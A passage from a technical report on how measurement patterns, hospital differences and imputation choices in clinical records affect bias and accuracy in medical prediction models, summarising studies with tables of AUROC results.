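| Oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, with heart and breathing rate | 0.72 |
| Oxygen saturation from arterial blood, with heart and breathing rate | 0.60 |
| Values measured through an arterial line only | 0.64 |
| Frequency of measurement only | 0.57 |

Most of the information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the finger. Skin colour affects its readings. Typical oximeter readings were 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients, while their arterial values were almost identical (97.6% and 97.4%). The model could therefore infer race from the oximeter's error.

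Measurement frequency contributed little to the prediction. Velichkovska and colleagues conclude that care practices do not significantly influence it, and the score of 0.57 is close to guessing. This fits the small gaps in blood pressure readings that Shi and colleagues found in Boston.

The result does not extend to all measurement patterns because, as the researchers point out, intensive care staff record vital signs more routinely than anything else. The study also required at least two measurements of every vital sign, which excluded the patients with the sparsest records. It did not look at laboratory tests, and gaps between groups may be larger in who gets one at all. But even 0.57 may overstate how differently staff treat patients within a hospital. The data come from many hospitals and the team did not match patients by hospital, so part of the signal could reflect where Black and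 White patients receive care.

The study is also small, and logistic regression oddly predicted race better from the oximeter, heart rate and breathing rate (AUROC 0.73) than from all the vital signs (0.61). Extra inputs should not lower the score that much if the model handles them well. The contrast between the oximeter and arterial blood is large enough to be convincing, but small differences between the other scores mean little.

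### Race from nurses' notes

Clinical notes show more directly what staff choose to record. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes for 28,032 patients from the Boston hospital and 29,807 from Columbia University's medical center in New York. They removed words that state a patient's race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the Columbia notes, they also removed the names of neighbourhoods and hospitals that could reveal race.

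A model based on word counts distinguished Black from White patients in the redacted notes with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 at Columbia. 42 physicians could not accurately tell the patients' race from the same notes. A model may therefore find revealing information in a record even when a human reader finds none.

Word counts let researchers see which words matter. Some words reflect differences in disease. For example, mentions of sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes pointed to Black patients. Others reflect what the nurse noticed or thought worth writing down. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness pointed to White patients. These signs matter in everyone, but nurses may overlook them on darker skin. The word "husband" also pointed to White patients, partly because more of the White women were married. But even among married women, nurses mentioned the husband more often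 if the patient was White.

These examples resemble informative presence in structured data. A missing mention of a bruise, like a missing lactate value, can mean that the patient had none or that nobody looked for one. The notes contained many such traces, and the model still performed well above chance in Boston after Adam and colleagues removed the strongest predictors. In a simulation, they also found that models trained on redacted notes could perpetuate existing biases in treatment decisions.

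### Does race become certain as the record grows?

Many features that each reveal a little about race might together reveal it almost completely, which computer scientists call redundant encoding. Suppose a yes/no feature is present in 55% of one group and 45% of another. A guess based on this feature alone is right 55% of the time. With 100 such features, each independent of the others within a group, a guess based on how many are present is right about 84% of the time. With 1,000, it is right 99.9% of the time.

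The argument assumes that the features are independent. If all 1,000 were copies of one another, the guess would still be right only 55% of the time. Real records lie somewhere in between, since a diabetes diagnosis, an insulin prescription and frequent glucose tests give largely the same information.

In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested this on a database of more than 7.7 million primary care patients, analysing the 5.18 million who met their criteria, including a recorded race. They first predicted race from names and addresses, using census figures on how common each surname is in each racial group and on the racial makeup of each neighbourhood. They then added more than 1,000 features covering age, insurance, yearly visit counts, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, with an indicator for each showing whether its value was missing.

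The additions made little difference. The AUROC rose from 0.983 to 0.985 when every patient was weighted equally, and from 0.893 to 0.907 when every racial group was. Race stayed especially uncertain for small groups. The model identified only 7% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients from names and addresses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that more data did not produce the near-certainty that the theory predicts.

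This is good evidence against the strong claim that any sufficiently rich record reveals race almost perfectly. It is weaker evidence about embeddings of de-identified hospital data, which contain no names or addresses. Medical features can barely improve a model that already scores 0.983, however informative they are by themselves. The team repeated the analysis without names and addresses and found that the other features never matched them, but that result is compatible with the scores of around 0.8 that Liao and colleagues report.

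The features included the number of blood pressure readings as well as their average, so the model had some access to measurement frequency. But Cheng and colleagues tested the features in broad sets and did not isolate frequency. Only language preference and tobacco use were less informative about race than the set made up of insurance and visit counts.

### Recoverable information and used information

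A probe shows what an embedding contains. Whether a prediction depends on that information is up to the prediction layer, which turns the embedding into a risk score. Suppose an embedding has two numbers: z₁ measures fluid in the lungs, and z₂ is 1 for men and 0 for women. Two teams build prediction layers on it:

- score = 2z₁ + 0z₂
- score = 2z₁ − 1z₂

A probe recovers sex perfectly in both cases because the embedding is the same. The first score does not use sex, while the second subtracts one point for every man, so at a common threshold it will miss ill men more often than equally ill women.

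Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the two properties separately, using 230,697 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital. They took frozen embeddings from six models and trained a linear layer on them to predict ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. They then subtracted the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from a given attribute, retrained the layer and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

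| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to recover but mattered most to the predictions. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in these falls, and how easily a probe could recover the attribute explained almost nothing more. Heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid in the lungs, so information about it can help a layer trained to detect those findings. Sex is only weakly associated with most of the ten findings.

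The gap in accuracy between racial groups, the third quantity, did not vary with either of the other two. Across nine models, the AUROCs of the best and worst predicted groups differed by 0.069 on average. Removing race from the embeddings of the six main models narrowed their gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to group differences in how common the findings are and how they look on the images. Chance also contributes, because estimates for small groups are unstable and the measure always compares the highest with the lowest.

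The experiment removed only linear traces of each attribute, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex (0.97) and race (0.91) afterwards. More importantly, the team retrained the prediction layer after each removal, so the layer could switch to other features that carry the same information. A small fall in accuracy therefore shows that accurate prediction does not require the attribute, but it does not show that the original layer ignored it. Similarly, adding test orders to a model that already has test results improves accuracy little, even though the combined model may rely heavily on the orders.

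Unlike X-ray embeddings, embeddings of health records can also capture how often patients were tested and for what. If layers use whatever is associated with their target, they may well use this measurement pattern, because test orders alone predict death in hospital well. If equally ill patients from different groups get different amounts of testing, a layer that uses the pattern will treat the groups differently even without using race itself. Removing race from the embedding might then leave much of the problem.

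### How much should a successful probe worry developers?

There is a good case for treating recoverability as a warning, because it shows that deleting the race column has not removed information about race from the embedding. This matters especially for foundation models, because developers reuse one embedding for many tasks and cannot foresee them all. Race may not help a model detect an enlarged heart, but it may help predict specialist referrals if doctors refer Black patients less often. A layer trained on past referrals could then use the same embedding to reproduce that disparity. Because of this risk, Liao and colleagues built a second model that separates sensitive attributes from the rest of the embedding.

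Being able to recover a patient's race, sex or age from an embedding is not in itself a harm. Age and sex affect the risk of many diseases and the normal range of many tests, so an embedding that revealed nothing about them would probably have lost useful medical information. Kim and colleagues' results show that a probe's score is a poor guide to how much a prediction depends on an attribute. The evidence on removing attributes is mixed, however. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) narrowed some gaps between age groups in missed disease by erasing linear traces of demographics from X-ray embeddings.

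Inferring race can even help detect unfairness. Cheng and colleagues note that many US agencies and lenders lack data on race, and that estimating it lets them look for disparities they could not otherwise measure. Inferring race also creates a legal risk, because a model that reconstructs it may in effect base decisions on it.

A failed probe does not prove that a model is fair, either. The hypothetical ward model from the start of this report missed three times as many deteriorating patients in the group that staff tested less. Missing data alone could cause that gap, even if no classifier could predict a patient's group from the embedding.

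## What happens when the hospital, or the way it works, changes?

A model learns what a test order means at the hospitals that supplied its training data. At another hospital, or at the same one a few years later, the same order can mean something else. The resulting errors can fall mainly on one group of patients even if every hospital treats all its own patients alike.

### The same order at two hospitals

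Suppose hospitals A and B each admit 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. Hospital A measures lactate in everyone. Hospital B leaves the choice to its doctors, who order the test for 200 patients, including 45 of the 50 with sepsis. A developer pools the records and trains a model whose only input is whether anyone ordered a lactate test.

| | Lactate ordered | Of these, sepsis | No lactate ordered | Of these, sepsis |
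|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 45 (22.5%) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |
| Pooled | 1,200 | 95 (7.9%) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) |

The model gives a risk of 7.9% to patients with an order and 0.6% to patients without one, so it predicts about 79 cases at hospital A and 21 at hospital B (16 among the tested patients and 5 among the others). Each hospital actually has 50. Because the total of 100 is correct, a calibration check on the pooled data would not reveal the error.

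Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each use these hospitals. In group 1, 800 patients go to A and 200 go to B, and in group 2 the numbers are reversed. Within each hospital, the groups have the same rate of sepsis and the same chance of a lactate test. If staff flag everyone whose predicted risk is above 5%, the results are as follows.

| | Sepsis cases | Predicted cases | Missed cases | False alarms | AUROC |
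|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 67.5 | 1 | 791 | 0.57 |
| Group 2 | 50 | 32.5 | 4 | 314 | 0.79 |

The model predicts twice as many cases in group 1 as in group 2, although the groups are equally ill. It misses more cases in group 2, but in group 1 it raises far more false alarms and ranks patients hardly better than guessing would.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, derive a formula that covers this situation. Let e(h) be the model's average error at hospital h, p(h) the group's share of that hospital's patients, and p̄ its share of all patients. If the error at each hospital is the same for every group, then

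error for the group = average error over all patients + covariance of p(h)/p̄ and e(h).

In the example, the error is +2.9 percentage points at A and −2.9 at B, which averages to zero. Group 1's relative share is 1.6 at A and 0.4 at B, so the covariance between share and error is 1.75 points, which equals the 17.5 surplus cases per 1,000 patients in the table. The covariance is zero if the group makes up the same share of patients at every hospital, or if the model's error is the same at every hospital.

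You and colleagues applied the formula at 82 eICU hospitals to prediction sets meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. They grouped patients by whether their record included a particular measurement. For one of the three models, a correction narrowed the gap from the 90% target by 0.5 points in pooled data, but widened it by 0.2 points once every group had the same hospital weights. Both changes could be due to chance. The algebra also applies to groups defined by race or insurance, but the size of the effect depends on how unevenly those groups are spread across hospitals, which they did not measure.

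### Can a model recognise the hospital?

A model given the hospital as an input could avoid the error in the example. It would predict a risk of 5% for every patient at A, and either 22.5% or 0.6% for each patient at B. But this works only at hospitals in the training data, and it lets the model use the hospital itself as a sign of disease.

The early evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. A neural network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped it do this, but it could also identify the hospital from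 most other parts of the image.

The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The combined score is higher because it includes many easy comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. On images from Indiana, the network scored 0.815.

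Zech and colleagues then varied the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it performed on images from elsewhere. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant in both unbalanced cases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a later study, similarly found that its models lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems.

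Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the shortcut. Zech and colleagues' network also separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

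Pathology foundation models turn microscope images of tissue into embeddings, and laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan the tissue. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from five centres. Using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83%.

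The team also traced wrong diagnoses to the neighbours that caused them. Their classifier assigned each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours in the embedding. If the centre had no effect, about one in five of the neighbours that caused a mistake would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it links the hospital's signature to errors.

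*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 centres and found deficits in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, classifiers identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

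Nearly every model encodes the hospital, so it is more useful to measure how strongly this information competes with the biology. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) found that, depending on the model, between 9% and 99% of patches were at least as close in embedding space to patches with different biology from the same centre as to patches with the same biology from another centre. Yet all 20 models distinguished tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93, so high accuracy on the medical task does not show that the hospital has little influence.

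Grisi and colleagues also included a model trained on ordinary photographs, and the centre could be identified from its embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 0.91. A model can therefore pick up a hospital's signature without training on medical images, because the signature is visible in the image. Further training can weaken the signature's influence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports better robustness across centres for every model tested.

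### The missing test on structured records

A search of preprints found no equivalent test on embeddings of structured hospital records, although one may exist. Such embeddings would probably reveal which hospital a record came from, because hospitals differ in which measurements they record, and embeddings from a single hospital already group patients by intensive care unit. These traces of the hospital could also explain why care features mattered more to sepsis predictions in eICU than in Boston.

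The pathology results do not settle the question, because a stain affects every part of an image, while a laboratory value in standard units may look the same wherever staff measured it. A fair test would first convert all records to common codes and units. Otherwise, a probe could identify a hospital merely because that hospital uses a different code for heart rate. The test would then compare a probe given the embedding with one given only the list of recorded tests and their times, to see how much of the hospital's signature comes from workflow.

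### Different patients or different care?

Even a clear difference between hospitals is hard to interpret. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an embedding flags patients at two hospitals as high-risk, based on their lactate. Among flagged patients, 67.6% die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second. The example uses unrealistically high death rates to keep the arithmetic simple. Two explanations fit the data equally well.

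| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk patients, first / second hospital | 30% / 70% | 34% / 66% |
| Errors in the flag | 10% | None |
| Deaths among high-risk patients | 80% / 80% | 67.6% / 77.3% |
| Deaths among other patients | 20% / 20% | 22.7% / 32.4% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 67.6% / 77.3% | 67.6% / 77.3% |

Under the first explanation, illness has the same effect at both hospitals. The flag is wrong for 10% of patients, and because the second hospital has more high-risk patients, a larger share of its flags are correct (95%, against 79% at the first). Under the second explanation, the flag is always right, but equally ill patients are more likely to die at the second hospital. Moving a high-risk patient from the first hospital to the second would raise the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points under the second explanation and leave it unchanged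 under the first.

About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap. But adding more patients could not show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same records. Shahin and colleagues prove more generally that comparing hospitals can refute a set of assumptions about shared biology but cannot establish that the biology is shared. Even finding no gap would not establish it, since two differences might cancel out.

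Outside information can help. For example, if a separate study showed that the flag was wrong for less than about 6% of patients at both hospitals, differences between the patients alone could not explain a gap of 9.6 points. Tests given to every patient also help, because doctors' choices then don't determine who has a result. The mathematics is the same if the two columns of patients come from two racial groups instead of two hospitals, so a difference in outcomes between groups with similar embeddings does not by itself show unequal treatment.

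### The curse of knowing

A model can also change the workflow it learned from. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, calls this the "curse of knowing". Suppose general practitioners measure cholesterol only in patients who seem at risk of heart disease. A missing value then suggests low risk, and a model learns to use it that way. Once doctors find out that the model uses cholesterol, they may order the test for more patients. A missing value would then no longer mean that a doctor judged the risk to be low, but the model would still treat it as a sign of low risk.

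Groenwold illustrated the effect with 20,000 simulated patients. Their risk depended on one quantity that doctors sometimes measured and another that never appeared in the data but influenced whether doctors ordered the test. The chance that the first quantity was missing ranged from 95% for the healthiest patients to under 1% for the sickest. A regression model received the measured value, or zero if it was missing, along with an indicator of whether it was missing. Groenwold then applied the model to 20,000 new patients under four measurement policies.

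| Who gets the test once the model is in use | AUROC | Average predicted risk minus true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | −0.4 points |
| Everyone | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
| Nobody | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

Under the old policy, the model did better than a model trained and tested on complete data (0.663), because a missing value also carried information about the unrecorded quantity. When doctors tested everyone, this advantage disappeared and the model overestimated the risk, because it had learned from a tested group that was sicker than average. The same happens at hospital A in the lactate example. Random testing was worse for the ranking, because the model gave a low risk to half the patients for no good reason.

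Multiple imputation, which fills in plausible values and does not use missingness as a predictor, scored 0.622 under the old policy and 0.663 with random testing. The 0.663 is probably too optimistic because the imputation used the patients' outcomes, which a doctor would not know when making a prediction.

The simulation shows how much damage a change in testing could do, but not how often doctors make such changes. Groenwold expects that to depend on how the hospital uses the model. A printed score chart shows doctors which measurements affect the score, whereas software that flags high-risk patients in the background may not change their habits. If only some clinics change their testing, the errors would also differ between clinics, and so between the patient groups that use them.

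### A new record system in Boston

Hospitals change their workflows for reasons unrelated to any model. One hospital, for example, changed its order form and cut routine blood draws by a quarter. In 2008, the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC replaced the software in its intensive care units. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured how this affected models that predict death and long stays in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019).

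The public version of MIMIC shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy, so researchers usually mix all years when they split the data for training and testing. Nestor and colleagues got permission to use the true year of care for 21,877 intensive care stays. For each year from 2003, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients.

The new software gave each measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, changed from 211 to 220045. For a model that used the original codes, heart rate values disappeared and values for an unknown measurement appeared. The missingness indicators then marked heart rate as missing, although nurses were still measuring it.

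| Largest fall in AUROC, random forest | Original codes | Codes grouped by clinical concept |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.10 | 0.03 |

For the results in the last column, the team grouped 181 codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so both codes for heart rate counted as the same measurement. An automatic method that compressed the original features into fewer numbers did not solve the problem. Most models that used the original codes recovered slowly, even with data from the new system. GRU-D began to recover after about two years.

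Most of the drop in predictive performance came from a change in how the software labelled measurements, and developers can largely prevent that drop if they know about the change. The rest is harder to explain because patients and treatment also changed over the years. Nestor and colleagues found that performance generally worsened more for smaller demographic groups, whose scores also varied more by chance.

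### Can a language model make records portable?

If hospitals name and record things differently, one solution is to translate their records into ordinary medical language before computing the embedding. *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of this called Record2Vec. A language model writes a short summary of 48 hours of intensive care, similar to doctors' shift handover notes, and a second model turns the summary into an embedding. Neither model is trained further on the hospital's data.

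The team used MIMIC-IV, the Swiss dataset HiRID, and private data from a third hospital system. They trained predictors on either MIMIC-IV or HiRID and tested them on the third system's data without using its outcomes.

| AUROC for death at the third hospital system | Trained there | Trained on MIMIC-IV | Trained on HiRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly grid, last value carried forward | 0.868 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
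| TSDE, an embedding trained at the source hospital | 0.890 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| TimesFM, a general time-series model | 0.658 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Record2Vec | 0.890 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Record2Vec transferred best, but its AUROC still fell by 0.17. The grid models' AUROC fell to chance, which suggests that their inputs no longer matched, since the hospitals recorded different variables on different scales. This drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of doctors' ordering habits.

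Ji and colleagues credit the summaries with smoothing out differences between hospitals in names, units and sampling habits. In their comparisons, embedding the full record text without a summary often worked best within one hospital and worst when the model moved to another. But for predicting death, a fixed text template (AUROC 0.71) did almost as well as the summaries (0.72), so much of the benefit may come from using words in place of local codes. Hegselmann and colleagues likewise think their text embeddings did better on some UK Biobank tasks mainly because they covered more medical codes.

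The predictors also forecast which of ten common blood tests staff would order in the next 24 hours. With Record2Vec, those trained on MIMIC-IV and HiRID found 95% and 97% of the tests ordered at the third hospital system, compared with 94% for a predictor trained there. Without the corresponding false alarm rates, these figures are little evidence that knowledge about workflow transferred, because a model that predicted every test for every patient would find 100%.

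After further training on only 16 patients from the new hospital system, Record2Vec came close in several tasks to a model trained on about 36,000 samples from that system. This makes it more practical to adapt a model to each hospital, although 16 patients are far too few to check how the adapted model treats different patient groups.

Ji and colleagues found no sign that the summaries make patients' sex easier to recover, since their probes predicted the same sex for every patient with every method, including the plain grids. But Liao and colleagues recovered sex from MIMIC-IV time series with an AUROC of 0.857, so the probes probably failed more because they were weak than because the information was missing. Ji and colleagues did not probe for race or hospital, so it is unknown how much information about either remains in the portable embeddings.

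## What happens to less-measured groups when gaps in the record are filled in?

Many prediction models require a value for every variable, so developers fill in, or impute, the values that nobody measured. The choice of method can substantially affect a patient group while barely changing the model's overall accuracy. No method is reliably the fairest, because the right way to fill a gap depends on why the value is missing.

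### Four ways to fill a gap

Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) compared four common imputation methods in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*. To see how they differ, suppose a woman's record has a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL but no result for urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Urea nitrogen the model receives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
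| Median | 16 | This is the median of all recorded results |
| Chained equations | Around 32 | Patients with a creatinine of 1.8 average 32 |
| Chained equations with group membership | Around 38 | Women with a creatinine of 1.8 average 38 |
| The same, with missingness indicators | Around 38, and a flag | The flag tells the model that nobody measured the value |

Because women have less muscle than men on average, they produce less creatinine, so the same level suggests worse kidney function in a woman. The second method does not account for this and makes her look healthier than she probably is.

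Chained equations, usually called MICE, work as follows:

1. Fill every blank with the median of its column.
2. Choose one test and fit a regression that predicts it from all the other columns, using the patients who had the test. Replace the filled-in values with random draws based on the regression.
3. Do the same for every other test, then repeat the whole round several times.
4. Run the entire procedure several times to get several completed datasets, train a model on each, and average the models' predictions.

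Jeanselme and colleagues used ten rounds of imputation and ten imputed datasets. Because the missing values are filled in with random draws, the datasets differ most where a value is hard to guess, and the averaged prediction reflects that uncertainty.

The method assumes that values are missing at random, given the columns it uses. Statisticians often recommend adding more columns, such as group membership, to make this assumption more plausible.

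### Three reasons for a gap

The interaction between patients and the health system determines what enters the record. Jeanselme and colleagues call this interaction clinical presence and describe three ways it can leave different gaps in different groups' records. Suppose every patient has a measurement X₁, but a second measurement, X₂, may be missing. The patient's illness and group can affect both measurements.

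With *limited access*, the patient's group directly affects whether X₂ is recorded (group → recording). For example, people whose insurance does not pay for annual check-ups will lack the results of those check-ups. If the dataset includes the group, and nothing else affects recording, X₂ is missing at random.

With *guidelines made for another group*, the path is group → X₁ → recording. A guideline may call for measuring X₂ only when X₁ falls in a certain range. Researchers have historically studied heart disease mainly in men, so the range may suit men's symptoms. A woman with different symptoms would then not get the second test. X₂ is again missing at random, this time because whether it is missing depends on X₁, which is recorded.

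With *tests recorded only on suspicion*, the value of X₂ affects whether it is recorded (X₂ → recording). Doctors measure or write down X₂ only if they expect it to be abnormal, perhaps because of a sign that never enters the record. Recording rates can also differ between groups if the disease affects X₂ differently in each. X₂ is therefore missing not at random, so using chained equations to fill it in is not justified.

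The recorded data cannot show which of the three is at work, and in a real hospital all of them may operate at once.

### A minority of one in a hundred

Jeanselme and colleagues simulated data to compare the methods when the cause of the gaps is known. Of the 10,100 simulated people, 100 belonged to a minority in which the disease looked different. The researchers removed values of X₂ according to each scenario in turn, only from the minority in the first two scenarios and only from the majority in the third. They then used a logistic regression to predict who had the disease. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

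Under limited access, all the methods had similar AUROCs for the population as a whole. For the minority, however, the AUROC differed by about 0.1 between chained equations with and without group membership, and including group membership left a smaller gap between minority and majority. Under the guideline scenario, the version without group membership was fairer. When doctors recorded tests on suspicion, there was no clear difference between the two versions.

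The overall AUROC did not reveal any of this because it would hardly change even if a model ranked the minority at random. If the disease is equally common in both groups, only about 2% of the pairs that AUROC compares include a minority member, and only about one in 10,000 consists of two.

The effect probably reverses because the imputation learns from different minority patients in each scenario. Under limited access, a regression that omits group membership learns how X₁ relates to X₂ almost entirely from the majority, so it gives minority patients values typical of the majority. Adding group membership corrects this. Under the guideline scenario, the minority patients with a recorded X₂ are those whose X₁ triggered the test, so a regression that treats the group separately has to extrapolate from these few patients to quite different ones. Jeanselme and colleagues say only that the extra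 column may add noise.

The simulation used only two measurements and a very small minority, so it cannot show how large the effect is in practice. It does suggest that a hospital could easily overlook such an effect. Each test set held 20% of the people, including about 20 from the minority. The team could detect a difference of 0.1 because it averaged 100 simulations, whereas a hospital has only one set of patients.

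### Who would get priority care?

Jeanselme and colleagues then applied the four methods to 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III who had survived their first 24 hours in intensive care. The model received the latest result of each of 67 laboratory tests from those 24 hours and predicted death within the following week. They chose death partly because it is less open to misdiagnosis than most outcomes, which separates the problem of missing inputs from that of missing labels.

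| Group | Average orders, first day | Comparison group | Average orders, first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 5.24 | All others | 5.86 |
| Women | 5.54 | Men | 6.03 |
| Publicly insured | 5.67 | Privately insured | 6.11 |
| Alive a week later | 5.68 | Died | 7.57 |

Black patients had 11% fewer orders than others, women 8% fewer than men, and publicly insured patients 7% fewer than privately insured ones. These are raw averages, and the last row shows how strongly orders depend on illness. Shi and colleagues adjusted for severity in the same database and found no consistent racial pattern in laboratory tests. The raw gaps are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment.

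Groups with fewer orders did not have many more missing tests, either. The average number of distinct tests was close to 40 in every one of these demographic groups, and paired groups differed by less than half a test. (Patients who died had more orders but fewer distinct tests, 37.2 against 40.8 for survivors, which would make more sense if the figure counted missing tests, although the paper describes it as tests performed.) The demographic groups differed mainly in how often staff repeated tests, so the latest value may have been older for the groups with fewer orders. Any unfairness from imputation in this experiment must come more from which values were missing, or from how well the method guessed them, than from the number of gaps.

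| Method | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.748 |
| Chained equations | 0.742 |
| Chained equations with group membership | 0.738 |
| The same, with missingness indicators | 0.786 |

The first three scores are too close to tell apart, since each has a standard deviation of about 0.01. To see how the choice would affect patients, the team assumed that a hospital could give extra care to the 30% with the highest predicted risk. A false negative is then a patient who died but was not in that 30%.

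The paper reports that adding group membership to plain chained equations halved prioritisation and doubled the false-negative gap, to the disadvantage of Black patients. The paper plots differences between groups, so "halved" may refer to the difference in prioritisation rather than the share of Black patients prioritised. Either way, the choice changed which patients the model would select for extra care, with no visible effect on overall accuracy.

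Of the four methods, adding group membership gave the smallest false-negative gap between women and men, but the largest gaps between Black and other patients and between publicly and privately insured patients. Groups that got priority more often did not consistently have a smaller share of deaths missed. Women got priority more often than men under every method, as did publicly insured patients compared with privately insured ones. Yet the model missed a larger share of deaths among women than among men, and a smaller share among publicly insured patients than among privately insured ones. Age may partly explain the insurance result, because Medicare patients are older and have a higher risk of death.

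The size of these gaps is uncertain. The test set had about 3,630 patients. If a tenth of them were Black and a tenth of those died, the false-negative rate for Black patients would depend on 36 deaths, and a single death would change it by almost three percentage points. The team estimated uncertainty by resampling only the test set, which does not show how much the gaps would change with different training data. The finding that equally accurate methods can treat groups differently is convincing, but I would not expect the same method to favour the same group at another hospital.

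Jeanselme and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, advising developers to record which groups patients belong to, find out how gaps arise, and test several imputation methods on each group.

### When missingness indicators help

In the simulation, missingness indicators improved on chained equations with group membership when doctors recorded tests on suspicion, but did harm when access was limited. Developers often add these indicators by default, and an AUROC of 0.786 against 0.738 in MIMIC-III seems to justify this.

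The difference arises because a blank is a useful sign of health when doctors test on suspicion, but is unrelated to illness within each group when blanks result from limited access. In the simulation, all the limited-access blanks were in the minority group, so the model had to estimate their effect from fewer than 80 people in the training data. A chance association between blanks and illness in that sample would raise or lower the score of every minority patient with a blank, distorting their ranking relative to other minority patients.

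A larger dataset would reduce the noise but could create a different error. Suppose 9,000 untested patients belong to a majority in which doctors skip the test for people who look well, and 2% of them die. Another 1,000 belong to a minority with poor access to testing, and 6% of them die. A model given only the indicator assigns all 10,000 a risk of 2.4%, which is slightly too high for the majority and far too low for the minority. The meaning of a blank can also change over time, as in Groenwold's simulation of doctors who began to test more people.

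In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021) trained a recurrent network with and without missingness indicators on 48,336 intensive care records from two public competitions. They compared the results across six age bands. The spread in the table is the difference in AUROC between the best and worst predicted bands, calculated from their results.

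| Task | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators | Spread by age without | Spread by age with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Length of stay, split at three days | 0.737 | 0.814 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Sepsis at any time in the stay | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.033 | 0.024 |

Indicators improved predictions of length of stay the most, with the largest gain among patients aged 35 or under, where AUROC rose from 0.707 to 0.862. Among patients aged 55 to 65, the gain was only 0.007. Predictions of death were slightly worse with indicators for two of the younger age bands, but these differences are well within chance because the youngest band had only 268 patients. Indicators did not clearly widen the differences between age groups overall. The study did not compare racial groups, and it did not analyse accuracy by sex because men and women had similar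 patterns of missing data.

The network without indicators still had some information about the gaps, because Singh and colleagues filled them with zeros, which a flexible network can often distinguish from real measurements. The table may therefore understate how much the pattern of measurement contributed to both models.

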